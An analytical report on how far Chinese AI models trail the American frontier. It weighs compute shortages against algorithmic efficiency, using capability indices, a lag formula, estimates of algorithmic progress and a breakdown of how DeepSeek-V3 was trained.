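# Compute or algorithms: what will set the pace at which Chinese AI approaches the frontier

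## What the question asks and how the lag is measured

The strongest large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots and coding assistants, have come from American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have followed some months behind. They have far less computing power because the United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, and China's own chip industry cannot yet make up the shortfall. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode in written form from late 2026, puts the American advantage in computing power at roughly 16 to one. It puts the best Chinese models only about six and a half months behind the best American ones.

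A lag of six and a half months is shorter than one would expect from a sixteenfold shortage of computing power. Either computing power matters less than the companies buying it think, or Chinese developers have so far made up for the shortage with cleverer training methods, imitation of stronger models, or chips rented abroad.

If China's shortage of compute sets the pace, the lag should grow as American data centres grow. If better algorithms set it, the lag could hold steady or shrink. But a method that both sides use helps both, so algorithms narrow the lag only where Chinese developers find or copy them faster than American developers adopt newer ones.

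In this report, the *frontier* means the most capable AI models from any country at a given date. The *lag* is the number of months between the first American model reaching a level of capability and the first Chinese model reaching it.

### Compute, chips and algorithms

To train a model, a developer runs huge quantities of text through it and nudges its internal numbers, the parameters, so that its predictions improve. All of this is arithmetic. *Training compute* is the total number of operations, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations):

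training compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation × time

Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip can perform up to about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. Ten thousand of them running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation deliver about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models and chips, estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026).

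Because chips differ in performance, analysts convert a stock of them into *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s with the same peak performance. This measure is useful but leaves out *utilisation*, the share of the peak that a training run achieves. No run reaches the peak, because chips spend some of their time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips.

Manufacturers stack *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM) right beside the processor so that it can feed in data quickly. A processor without enough HBM sits idle waiting for data, however high its peak speed. HBM is scarce in China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* names the volume of advanced chips and memory as the binding constraint on Chinese computing power, ahead of electricity, which China has in plenty.

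How long a chip waits for others depends on the links between them. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split it across many chips, which must keep exchanging partial results. A *scale-up domain* is a group of chips with links so fast that software can treat the group almost as one machine. Traffic that leaves the group travels over a slower network, so a bigger domain can partly make up for weaker chips.

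*Algorithmic efficiency* describes how little compute a method needs to reach a given capability, and researchers state its progress as a factor per year. With a factor of three, a result that needs nine units of compute today needs three next year and one the year after. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In Epoch AI's table, DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) used an estimated 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a fifth as much as GPT-4, and scores about 20 points higher on the capability index explained below. Only part of this gain comes from better training methods. DeepSeek-V3.2 can also spend more computation on each answer, and some of the gain may come from *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

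The *compute ratio* is how many times more training compute the leading American developer uses than the leading Chinese one. The 16-to-one figure compares whole countries instead. The ratio between developers is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that training took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, but labels both estimates speculative. The ratio to DeepSeek-V4-Pro is about seven using the GPT-5 estimate and about fifty using the Grok 4 estimate.

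### Epoch's comparison of the two countries

To date a Chinese model against the American record, one needs a scale on which two models can come out equal. The scale that analysts of the lag cite most is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests with marked answers. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a pseudonymous analyst's article, explains how it works. The idea, item response theory, comes from exams for people. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the distance between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

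expected score = σ(a × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A test's difficulty, D, is the capability at which a model scores 50% on it, and the slope, a, measures how sharply scores rise around that point. One statistical fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so a model doesn't need to have taken every test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is at 130 on the capability scale and GPT-5 (August 2025) is at 150.

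Epoch AI calculates the gap between Chinese and American models for each day. It takes the score of the best Chinese model available that day and finds the last date when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap is the time since that date. Since 2023 it has averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14. The longest gap was behind GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and which no Chinese model passed until May 2024.

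The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025, so it covers none of the Chinese models of 2026. By then, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had the best Chinese score, about 145.3 against 146.8 for o3, a difference larger than the one-point tolerance. Epoch's rule therefore gives a gap of about eight months for mid-December, a little above the average.

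In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, the first Chinese model to score above o3 is Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, a little over nine months after o3. By April, several Chinese models had matched GPT-5, which was released the previous August, a lag of about eight months.

Published figures are often shorter than that, partly because of the direction in which they measure the gap. scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the frontier was where the laggard is now) from a forward-looking one (how long the laggard will need to reach today's frontier). Nearly every published figure is backward-looking, because that gap can be calculated from the record without a forecast. The backward-looking gap also depends heavily on the day it is measured. It is narrowest on the day a strong Chinese model is released, then grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release,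 unless the American leader stays at the same level. An average over all days therefore tends to exceed a figure calculated on launch day.

### The American government's assessment

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs its own tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, examines a model that Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, then fitted a simpler version of the exam model to results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models. This version has no slopes, so the chance that model i solves task j is σ(θ_i − δ_j), where θ_i is the model's capability and δ_j is the task's difficulty. On the scale of the published charts, 400 more points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solves half of a set of equally hard tasks would solve ten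 out of eleven if it gained 400 points.

At launch, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in December 2025. In cyber capabilities (finding and exploiting software flaws), it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, in February 2026. Z.ai made a stronger claim for the model's coding ability, placing it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

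*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI published a later assessment on 17 September, covering the cyber capabilities of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. That assessment doesn't update the general figure.

### Chinese models and open-weight models

An *open-weight* model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed, so writers easily confuse the lag between open and closed models with the lag between Chinese and American ones. The Tom's Hardware headline *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* is an example.

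Not all Chinese models are open-weight, and not all open-weight models are Chinese. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only as an online service, without releasing its weights. Open-weight models from outside China include Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models had an average lag of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, slightly longer than the three months it found for January 2023 to October 2025. The seven-month lag since 2023 is for Chinese models, a different group, so comparing it with the four-month figure does not show that China has nearly halved its lag, which may well have grown.

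### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

The same open-weight study gives two measures of the gap that seem to conflict, and the reason they differ explains much of the disagreement among published figures. Besides the four months, Epoch AI reports an average gap of 8 ECI points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). In a separate study, Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At that rate, 8 points takes just under seven months. The time between OpenAI's own models also supports the longer estimate, since GPT-5.5 came eight and a half months after GPT-5 and scores about 8 points higher.

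Most of the discrepancy comes from how catching up is defined. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch AI draws many random resamples of the benchmark results and refits the index on each. An open-weight model counts as level with an earlier American leader if it beats that leader in at least 5% of the resamples, so it may count as level with a model that is very probably better. Epoch also reports that the average lag would be six months if the open model's best estimate had to be strictly higher than the leader's.

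The last month or so probably arises because the frontier moves in jumps. For example, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. The top American score stayed near 150 from GPT-5's release in August 2025 until 17 November, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.5 the next day. On the strict reading, the frontier was last no better than Kimi K2.6 on 17 November, five months before Kimi K2.6's release. A straight line from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro crosses 151.6 in late September, which makes the gap almost seven months. If Kimi K2.6 counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro, as on the generous reading, the date moves to the day before GPT-5.2's release on 11 December, and the gap drops to a little over four months.

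None of these readings contains an error, but the 5% test resolves uncertainty in favor of one side only. It is therefore better for judging whether Chinese AI could have caught up by now than for measuring how far behind it is. Six or seven months is the fairer conversion of Epoch's 8 points into time.

### The standing in late 2026

In November 2026 the press reported a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, presented Epoch's figure as a gap "in intelligence". On Epoch's own page, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry measures only the hacking skill of open-weight models, and places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier on the *Cyber* ECI.

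Estimates of the lag in cyber capabilities also vary with the test. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GLM-5.2 about four months behind the frontier on 70 short cyber tasks and about seven months behind in simulated attacks on whole networks. The institute is less confident in the second result because it is based on fewer scenarios. For most of 2025, the institute had put the lag at six to ten months, so there are signs that it narrowed somewhat up to the summer, at least on cyber.

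The most detailed estimate of general capability for a model from the second half of 2026 is for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July. Using the benchmarks available in the first days, scaling01 computed a preliminary ECI of 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. That score falls between those of two American models, which gives a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months; fitted trend lines for the two countries give 6.1 months. These are one analyst's calculations from limited data, but they agree fairly well with CAISI's estimate of six months for GLM-5.2 a month earlier and with the six and a half months that 80,000 Hours reports across dozens of tests. Qian reads the ECI record the same way and sees no sign that China is about to catch up.

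Using a different index, the Intelligence Index from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, scaling01 puts Kimi K3 only about a month and a half behind. The index doesn't adjust for how hard each benchmark is, and 58% of it consists of tasks for AI agents and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 is strong. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

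Scores on the Artificial Analysis index from August and November 2026 also cannot be compared directly, because the index's method changed in between. Ahmed mentions the change and gives scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both models were scored under the same rules, so the 18-point gap between them is a fair comparison. But the difference between the 47 and a Chinese model's score from August would reflect both changes in the models and the change in method, and only rescoring the older models under the new rules could separate the two. Such changes are hard to avoid. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is the product of an era and that no single set can measure models over several years.

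Percentage gaps are an even worse measure, because a difference in scores can't be converted into time without knowing how fast scores are rising. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, under a headline that would make the question moot. On the ECI, Kimi K2.6 has 95% of the score of GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released the same week. That percentage is meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary, and it doesn't change the gap in months.

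### What the benchmarks miss

Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, and the questions can end up in the training data, whether or not developers intend it. A private test guards against both problems, and CAISI has one for software engineering called PortBench. In PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language and is graded on how many hidden checks the result passes. In SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, a model repairs real software projects. The scores are percentages.

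| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (not public) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and by 36 on the private one. Some of the difference between these gaps could be compression, since scores bunch together near the top of a scale. Converting the scores to odds corrects for this. GPT-5.5's odds of success are 1.4 times those of GLM-5.2 on the public test and 5 times on the private one, a difference that compression cannot explain. Claude Opus 4.8's odds, though, are about 2.2 times those of GLM-5.2 on both tests. Tuning to public tests would explain the GPT-5.5 result but not the Opus one, and the two benchmarks also test different kinds of work. The table makes it likely that public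 scores overstate GLM-5.2's ability, but it doesn't show how many months that adds to its lag.

Epoch AI considers the same bias plausible for open-weight models in general. scaling01 found a related bias in Moonshot's choice of tests for Kimi K3. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, 24 covered vision and agentic tasks, and none covered cybersecurity or long documents.

Some errors favour Chinese models, but others understate their abilities. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. According to The Decoder, the UK institute also warns that it did not tune its set-up to the open models and may slightly understate their abilities.

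All these methods date a model by its release, but the leading American companies do not release everything they have. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but scaling01 points out that its staff had access to a version of the model from 24 February. Any lag behind that model is six weeks longer if counted from the earlier date.

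## How compute and algorithmic efficiency trade against each other

To judge whether a lag of six or seven months is long or short for a sixteenfold shortage of compute, one has to convert the shortage into months. Effective compute allows a simple conversion.

### A formula for the lag

Suppose that the leading American developer's training compute grows by a factor c each year and that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor a. The leader's effective compute then grows by a factor ca. The leading Chinese developer, the follower, trains with R times less compute (R is the compute ratio) and gets the leader's methods d years late. After t years, starting from a leader's effective compute of E:

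leader's effective compute = E × (ca)^t

follower's effective compute = E × (ca)^t / (R × a^d)

If capability depends only on effective compute, the follower stands where the leader stood when the leader's effective compute was smaller by a factor of R × a^d. The lag L is the time the leader took to grow by that factor, so (ca)^L = R × a^d. Taking logarithms gives

L = (ln R + d ln a) / ln(ca)

With c = 5 and a = 3, the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so a tenfold shortage equals about ten months of growth. The table gives the lag for other values, with c fixed at 5.

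| Compute ratio (R) | Algorithmic progress per year (a) | Delay before methods reach the follower (d) | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | none | 10 months |
| 10 | 3 | 6 months | 13 months |
| 10 | 3 | as long as the lag | 17 months |
| 10 | 6 | none | 8 months |
| 20 | 3 | none | 13 months |
| 100 | 3 | none | 20 months |

Each doubling of R adds about three months to the lag, and each month of delay in methods adds about 0.4 months. In the third row, the follower gets a method only when it reaches the capability the leader had when first using that method. This means d = L, which removes the variable a from the formula and leaves L = ln R / ln c, so the lag depends on compute alone.

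Progress that both sides share therefore shortens the lag from 17 months to ten or eight, but never removes it, because the follower still has R times less effective compute. The lag stays constant if R does, and would grow by three months a year if R doubled every year. To cancel a tenfold compute shortage at a = 3, the follower's methods would have to be about 25 months ahead of the leader's.

Slower growth at the frontier also makes the lag longer, because the leader needs more time to make the same progress. If c falls from 5 to 2 while R stays at 10, the lag rises from 10 months to 15.

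For the national compute ratio of 16 to one, with a = 3 and no delay, the formula gives a lag of 12 months, nearly twice the six and a half observed. A lag of six and a half months corresponds to a ratio of only about four. The compute gap between the leading Chinese and American developers may be smaller than the national gap, since American companies divide their country's chips among several rival developers and many other uses. If not, a is too low or the formula leaves out something that helps the follower.

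The formula ignores that developers release models in jumps and that reasoning models also gain from computing longer on each answer, which training compute does not capture. The value of c matters little. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of 4.1 times a year for notable models, and using that figure instead of five lengthens the ten-month lag by less than a month. The formula's assumptions about methods are more open to question. It assumes that a method saves the same share of compute at every scale, that a shortage of chips doesn't slow the search for new methods, and that the follower learns from the leader's methods but never from its models.

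### How fast algorithms improve

The usual figure of three times a year goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on standard collections of text. The starting point was a *scaling law*, an equation that predicts a model's loss (its error in guessing the next piece of text) from its number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

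loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other constants are fitted to the data. To capture progress, the study multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so a newer model counts as bigger than an older one of the same size. It tried about 90 versions of the equation and picked one that predicted held-out models well. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months (95% interval: five to 14 months), which is a factor of 2.8 a year (range: 1.8 to 5.3). Growth in compute still contributed more to the improvement than algorithms did.

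The method assumes that all developers' software is equally good on any given date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which shares an author with the paper, calls that assumption clearly false and reports a calculation by the economist Parker Whitfill that the true rate could be up to nine times slower. The estimate also covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the later stages that produced reasoning models.

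*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) uses the capability scale behind the ECI instead of loss. It assumes that capability = k × log(training compute) + b, where b stands for the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute, and the paper uses 12, all from Meta's Llama families. Once k is fixed, the rise in b over time translates into a reduction in the compute needed for the same capability. The main estimate is a reduction of about sixfold a year, but the range across model families runs from twofold to 50-fold, mostly because 12 models give such an imprecise estimate of k. Epoch AI also lists two alternative calculations from the same work, with central values of tenfold and 20-fold.

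The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, reports much higher numbers in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Progress at the frontier is instead the amount by which better methods raise the best capability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute. To estimate catch-up progress, the paper takes a score on the Artificial Analysis index, finds the successive models that reached it with less training compute than any before, and fits a line through them. Across scores and models from 2023 to 2025, the median slope is 16 times a year, and an average with subjective weights is 57. The paper's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of two to 200.

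Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. At that rate, the training compute needed to reach a given score would fall roughly 40-fold in a year.

In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, suspected that the result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which many people think made up for inefficient methods with sheer compute. He withdrew the objection because, without those models, the median stayed at 16 times a year and the weighted average fell only to 44. His other objections stand. The individual slopes run from about two to 30,000 times a year, a spread that would cast doubt on any method. Later models are also more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models move some of the compute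 from training to answering. Still, he agreed that three times a year is too low an estimate for catch-up. He forecast that matching DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp a year later would take about 13 times less compute, and the MIRI author forecast 20 times less.

The more relevant rate for the Chinese lag is the catch-up rate, g, the factor by which the compute needed for an existing capability falls each year. The same reasoning as before gives a lag of L = ln R / ln(cg), where R is the compute shortage. If g is 20, a tenfold shortage means a lag of six months. If the shortage is sixteenfold, MIRI's range of 16 to 60 for g gives a lag of about six to eight months, and the observed lag falls within that range.

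I would not read this agreement as confirming the formula, because Chinese models were among those used to estimate g, so the estimate already reflects some of the catching up that the formula is meant to explain. The agreement does show that a large compute shortage is compatible with a short lag, provided that catching up takes much less compute than leading.

In the original formula, a follower that gets every method immediately catches up at the rate a and no faster, so something else must explain why catching up takes so much less compute than the formula implies. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* points to distillation, synthetic training data written by stronger models, and the encouragement of knowing that something can be done. These advantages can greatly shorten the lag, but they exist only while someone else is ahead, so they cannot take a follower past the leader.

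### Gains that appear only at scale

This report has so far assumed that a method is worth the same to everyone who has it. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption. They first removed improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, to see how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Combined with the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design that processes text step by step, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7.

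None of these savings comes close to the 22,000-fold saving that Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. So Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes to compare how loss fell with compute. The part of the loss above the unavoidable minimum fell as C^(−0.093) for the Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is training compute, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. A Transformer without the refinements made since 2017 had almost the same slope as a modern one, so those refinements seem to help equally at any scale.

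They then extrapolated to a typical large training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP:

- The switch from LSTMs to Transformers saves a factor of 352.
- A better division of compute between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling after a 2022 model, saves another 3.7.
- Everything else they counted saves 2.6.

The product is about 3,360, or a factor of 2.1 per year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, both of which help more in larger training runs.

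This changes what a means in the lag formula. Some of what looks like a steady arrival of better methods is the leader's own growth in compute, which gets more and more out of a few old inventions. Suppose that effective compute grows as C^(1+s) instead of in proportion to C. If 88% of a threefold yearly gain comes from scale in this way, s is about 0.6. The lag for R = 10, with no delay in methods, becomes

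L = (1 + s) ln R / ln(ca) = 1.6 × ln 10 / ln 15 ≈ 1.36 years

or about 16 months instead of ten. That is almost as long as if the follower got no methods early. It has the methods, but at its smaller scale they do less for it.

A lag of six and a half months would then correspond to a compute ratio of only 2.5, which looks too low. So either scale matters less at today's sizes than it did in the move from LSTMs to Transformers, or Chinese developers get a lot of help from American models.

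The exact share is uncertain. The experiments ran for three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips, a 2017 design, with models of at most 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two slopes by a quarter can move the total saving anywhere from a factor of 485 to a factor of 35,860. The choice of baseline matters even more. Mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the model for each piece of text, improve by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs as compute grows. They show no yearly progress compared with ordinary Transformers, because the saving is a constant factor of two.

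Researchers disagree about how far past algorithmic progress depended on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that it is wrong to model capability by simply multiplying compute by efficiency, and that past progress has been conclusively shown to favour large scales. It sketches an extreme case in which better algorithms add to capability only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. Epoch AI is less convinced and gives much of the credit to better data. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which the changes in model design can hardly explain. Over that time, developers replaced raw web text with filtered and synthetic text, at great expense. Capabilities had also kept rising over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which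 better data explains more easily than gains from scale.

The distinction matters for China because improving data may require fewer chips. A follower can filter text, commission expert examples and build training exercises with a modest number of chips, although generating synthetic data takes compute. If data is the main source of progress, the ten-month figure is more accurate than the 16-month one.

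### Whether researchers can replace chips

Developers also use compute for experiments, trying out new methods in test runs before they commit a large training run to them. A developer short of chips might make up for this with more or better researchers, who choose their experiments carefully. Or it might find that ideas are easy to come up with and that only large tests can sort the good ones from the bad.

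Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out from the behaviour of four developers: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They wanted to know whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips, but the same quantity bears on the Chinese shortage. It is the elasticity of substitution, σ. Above one, researchers can largely stand in for compute. Near zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute. Firms reveal σ by how they respond to prices:

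ln(K / H) = σ ln(w / r) + constant

Between 2014 and 2024, the price of research compute (r) fell sharply relative to wages (w), and the firms used much more compute (K) relative to their number of employees (H). From 27 yearly observations, Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

The second version of the model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments. If a method must be tested in a run near the size of the latest large model, that number depends on research compute divided by training compute. Because the largest runs grew so fast, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero and implies that researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

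Neither estimate is very reliable. The firms do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every firm and year, based on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Using this fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression. The first estimate is not very stable either. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line, when compute is priced differently.

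*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and says that much depends on whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. For a Chinese developer, it also matters whose training runs set the size. A developer with a tenth of the American research compute and a tenth of the training compute can run as many experiments near the size of its own largest model as an American developer can near the size of its largest. It is therefore at no disadvantage in finding methods that work at its own scale, but it lacks the compute to test methods at the size of the leader's next model.

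That handicap would matter if the most valuable methods looked unimpressive in small tests, which Gundlach and colleagues think possible. Conversely, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on the pre-training of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A developer with few chips would miss some good methods and waste large runs on some bad ones. This would lengthen the delay d in the lag formula, but the effect is moderate, since a full year's delay adds about five months to the lag.

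### When the leader copies the follower

Chinese developers also invent methods of their own, but any progress this brings towards the frontier may not last. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why by distinguishing two effects of greater efficiency. The *access effect* lowers the cost of reaching a given performance, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* raises the performance that a given budget can achieve, which benefits the biggest spender too. By the time a smaller developer can afford to match the best existing model, the same improvement has helped the larger developer build a better one.

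Their argument is conceptual and doesn't include estimates of the size of either effect, but we can use the lag formula to work through an example. Suppose that, with c = 5, a = 3 and R = 10, the follower finds a method that doubles efficiency. Its lag falls from ten months to seven. The leader then adopts the method and runs it on ten times as much compute as the follower has. Both now have twice the effective compute they would have had without the method, so the ratio between them returns to ten.

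The usual backward-looking measure of the lag would be slow to show this. For about seven months after the leader adopted the method, the follower would still be passing levels that the leader had reached before adopting it, so the measured lag would stay at seven months. It would then climb back to ten months over the following three. A burst of Chinese invention could therefore make the lag look permanently shorter for more than half a year after the leader had adopted the same methods.

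If a method works better at scale, a follower with less compute gains less from copying it than the leader does. Based on the slopes that Gundlach and colleagues measured, a developer with ten times the compute gets about 2.4 times as large a saving from switching from LSTMs to Transformers.

How often leaders copy followers depends on who can see whose methods. Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone has equal access to improvements, then drop the assumption. OpenAI described the design, data and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023, and advances at the leading companies now spread mainly through leaks, parallel discovery and staff who change jobs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight Chinese model can inspect its design. The leaders' secrecy therefore makes followers wait longer to adopt their methods, while leaders can still adopt followers' methods quickly.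 A follower keeps its advantage longest with methods that the leader has no use for, such as ways around the weaknesses of a particular chip.

According to Pilz and colleagues, a smaller developer can catch up without more compute on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget can add almost nothing. As the leading developers approach such a limit, better methods help them less but continue to help those behind them. A Chinese model could therefore match an American one at a particular job, such as routine translation, and still be many months behind on the hardest problems.

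## DeepSeek-V3: a strong model from a small training run

In December 2024, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, the best-known case of methods making up for a shortage of chips, with open weights and a detailed account of its training. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, funds the company through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of an interview with him.

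V3 was trained on 2,048 H800 chips. Nvidia built the H800 with slower links between chips than the H100 to comply with American export rules. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the run as follows, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. A token is a word or a fragment of one.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
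| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total is equivalent to running the whole cluster for 57 days. DeepSeek notes that it excludes all research and test runs before the official one. It also seems to exclude some of the post-training. DeepSeek taught V3 to reason by distilling a model from its R1 series, and the 5,000 chip-hours listed for post-training can hardly have been enough to train that R1 model.

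DeepSeek has not published what it spent beyond the final training run. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for a minority of spending on research compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, two other Chinese developers. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, makes a similar point about Anthropic, which spent tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet but would not have needed to raise billions if that had been its only expense. The $5.6 million can therefore be compared with the cost of another company's final run, but not with its total budget.

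### What each technique saves

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so using fewer parameters saves compute directly. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but as a mixture-of-experts model it uses only 37 billion for any one token. In most layers, a router picks eight of 256 sub-networks, called experts, and one more expert processes every token. This gives

training compute ≈ 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

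which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10^24. Using all 671 billion parameters would have taken 18 times as much. The true saving is smaller (a factor of two in Gundlach and colleagues' comparison), because a model that used all its parameters would also be better.

If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold them fall behind while the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which lowers the model's quality somewhat. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias that affects only which experts the router chooses. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones.

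V3's compressed attention saves memory when the model generates text. A model normally keeps a set of numbers for every earlier token, called the *KV cache*, so that it doesn't have to recompute them, and this takes up scarce high-bandwidth memory. V3 stores only one compressed vector per layer for each token, plus a small record of the token's position, and rebuilds the rest when needed. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025), the company's paper on its hardware, reports a cache of 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. The compression does little for pre-training, where the model processes finished text, but it makes the model cheaper to run.

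V3 also does most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed and saves memory. But eight bits can represent only 256 different values, and if one unusually large number stretches the scale, many small ones round to zero. DeepSeek therefore used a separate scale for every 128 activations (the numbers passing through the model) and for every block of 128 × 128 parameters. The H800 also adds up 8-bit products with too little precision, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one of DeepSeek's tests, so the software moves the partial sums to more precise registers after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

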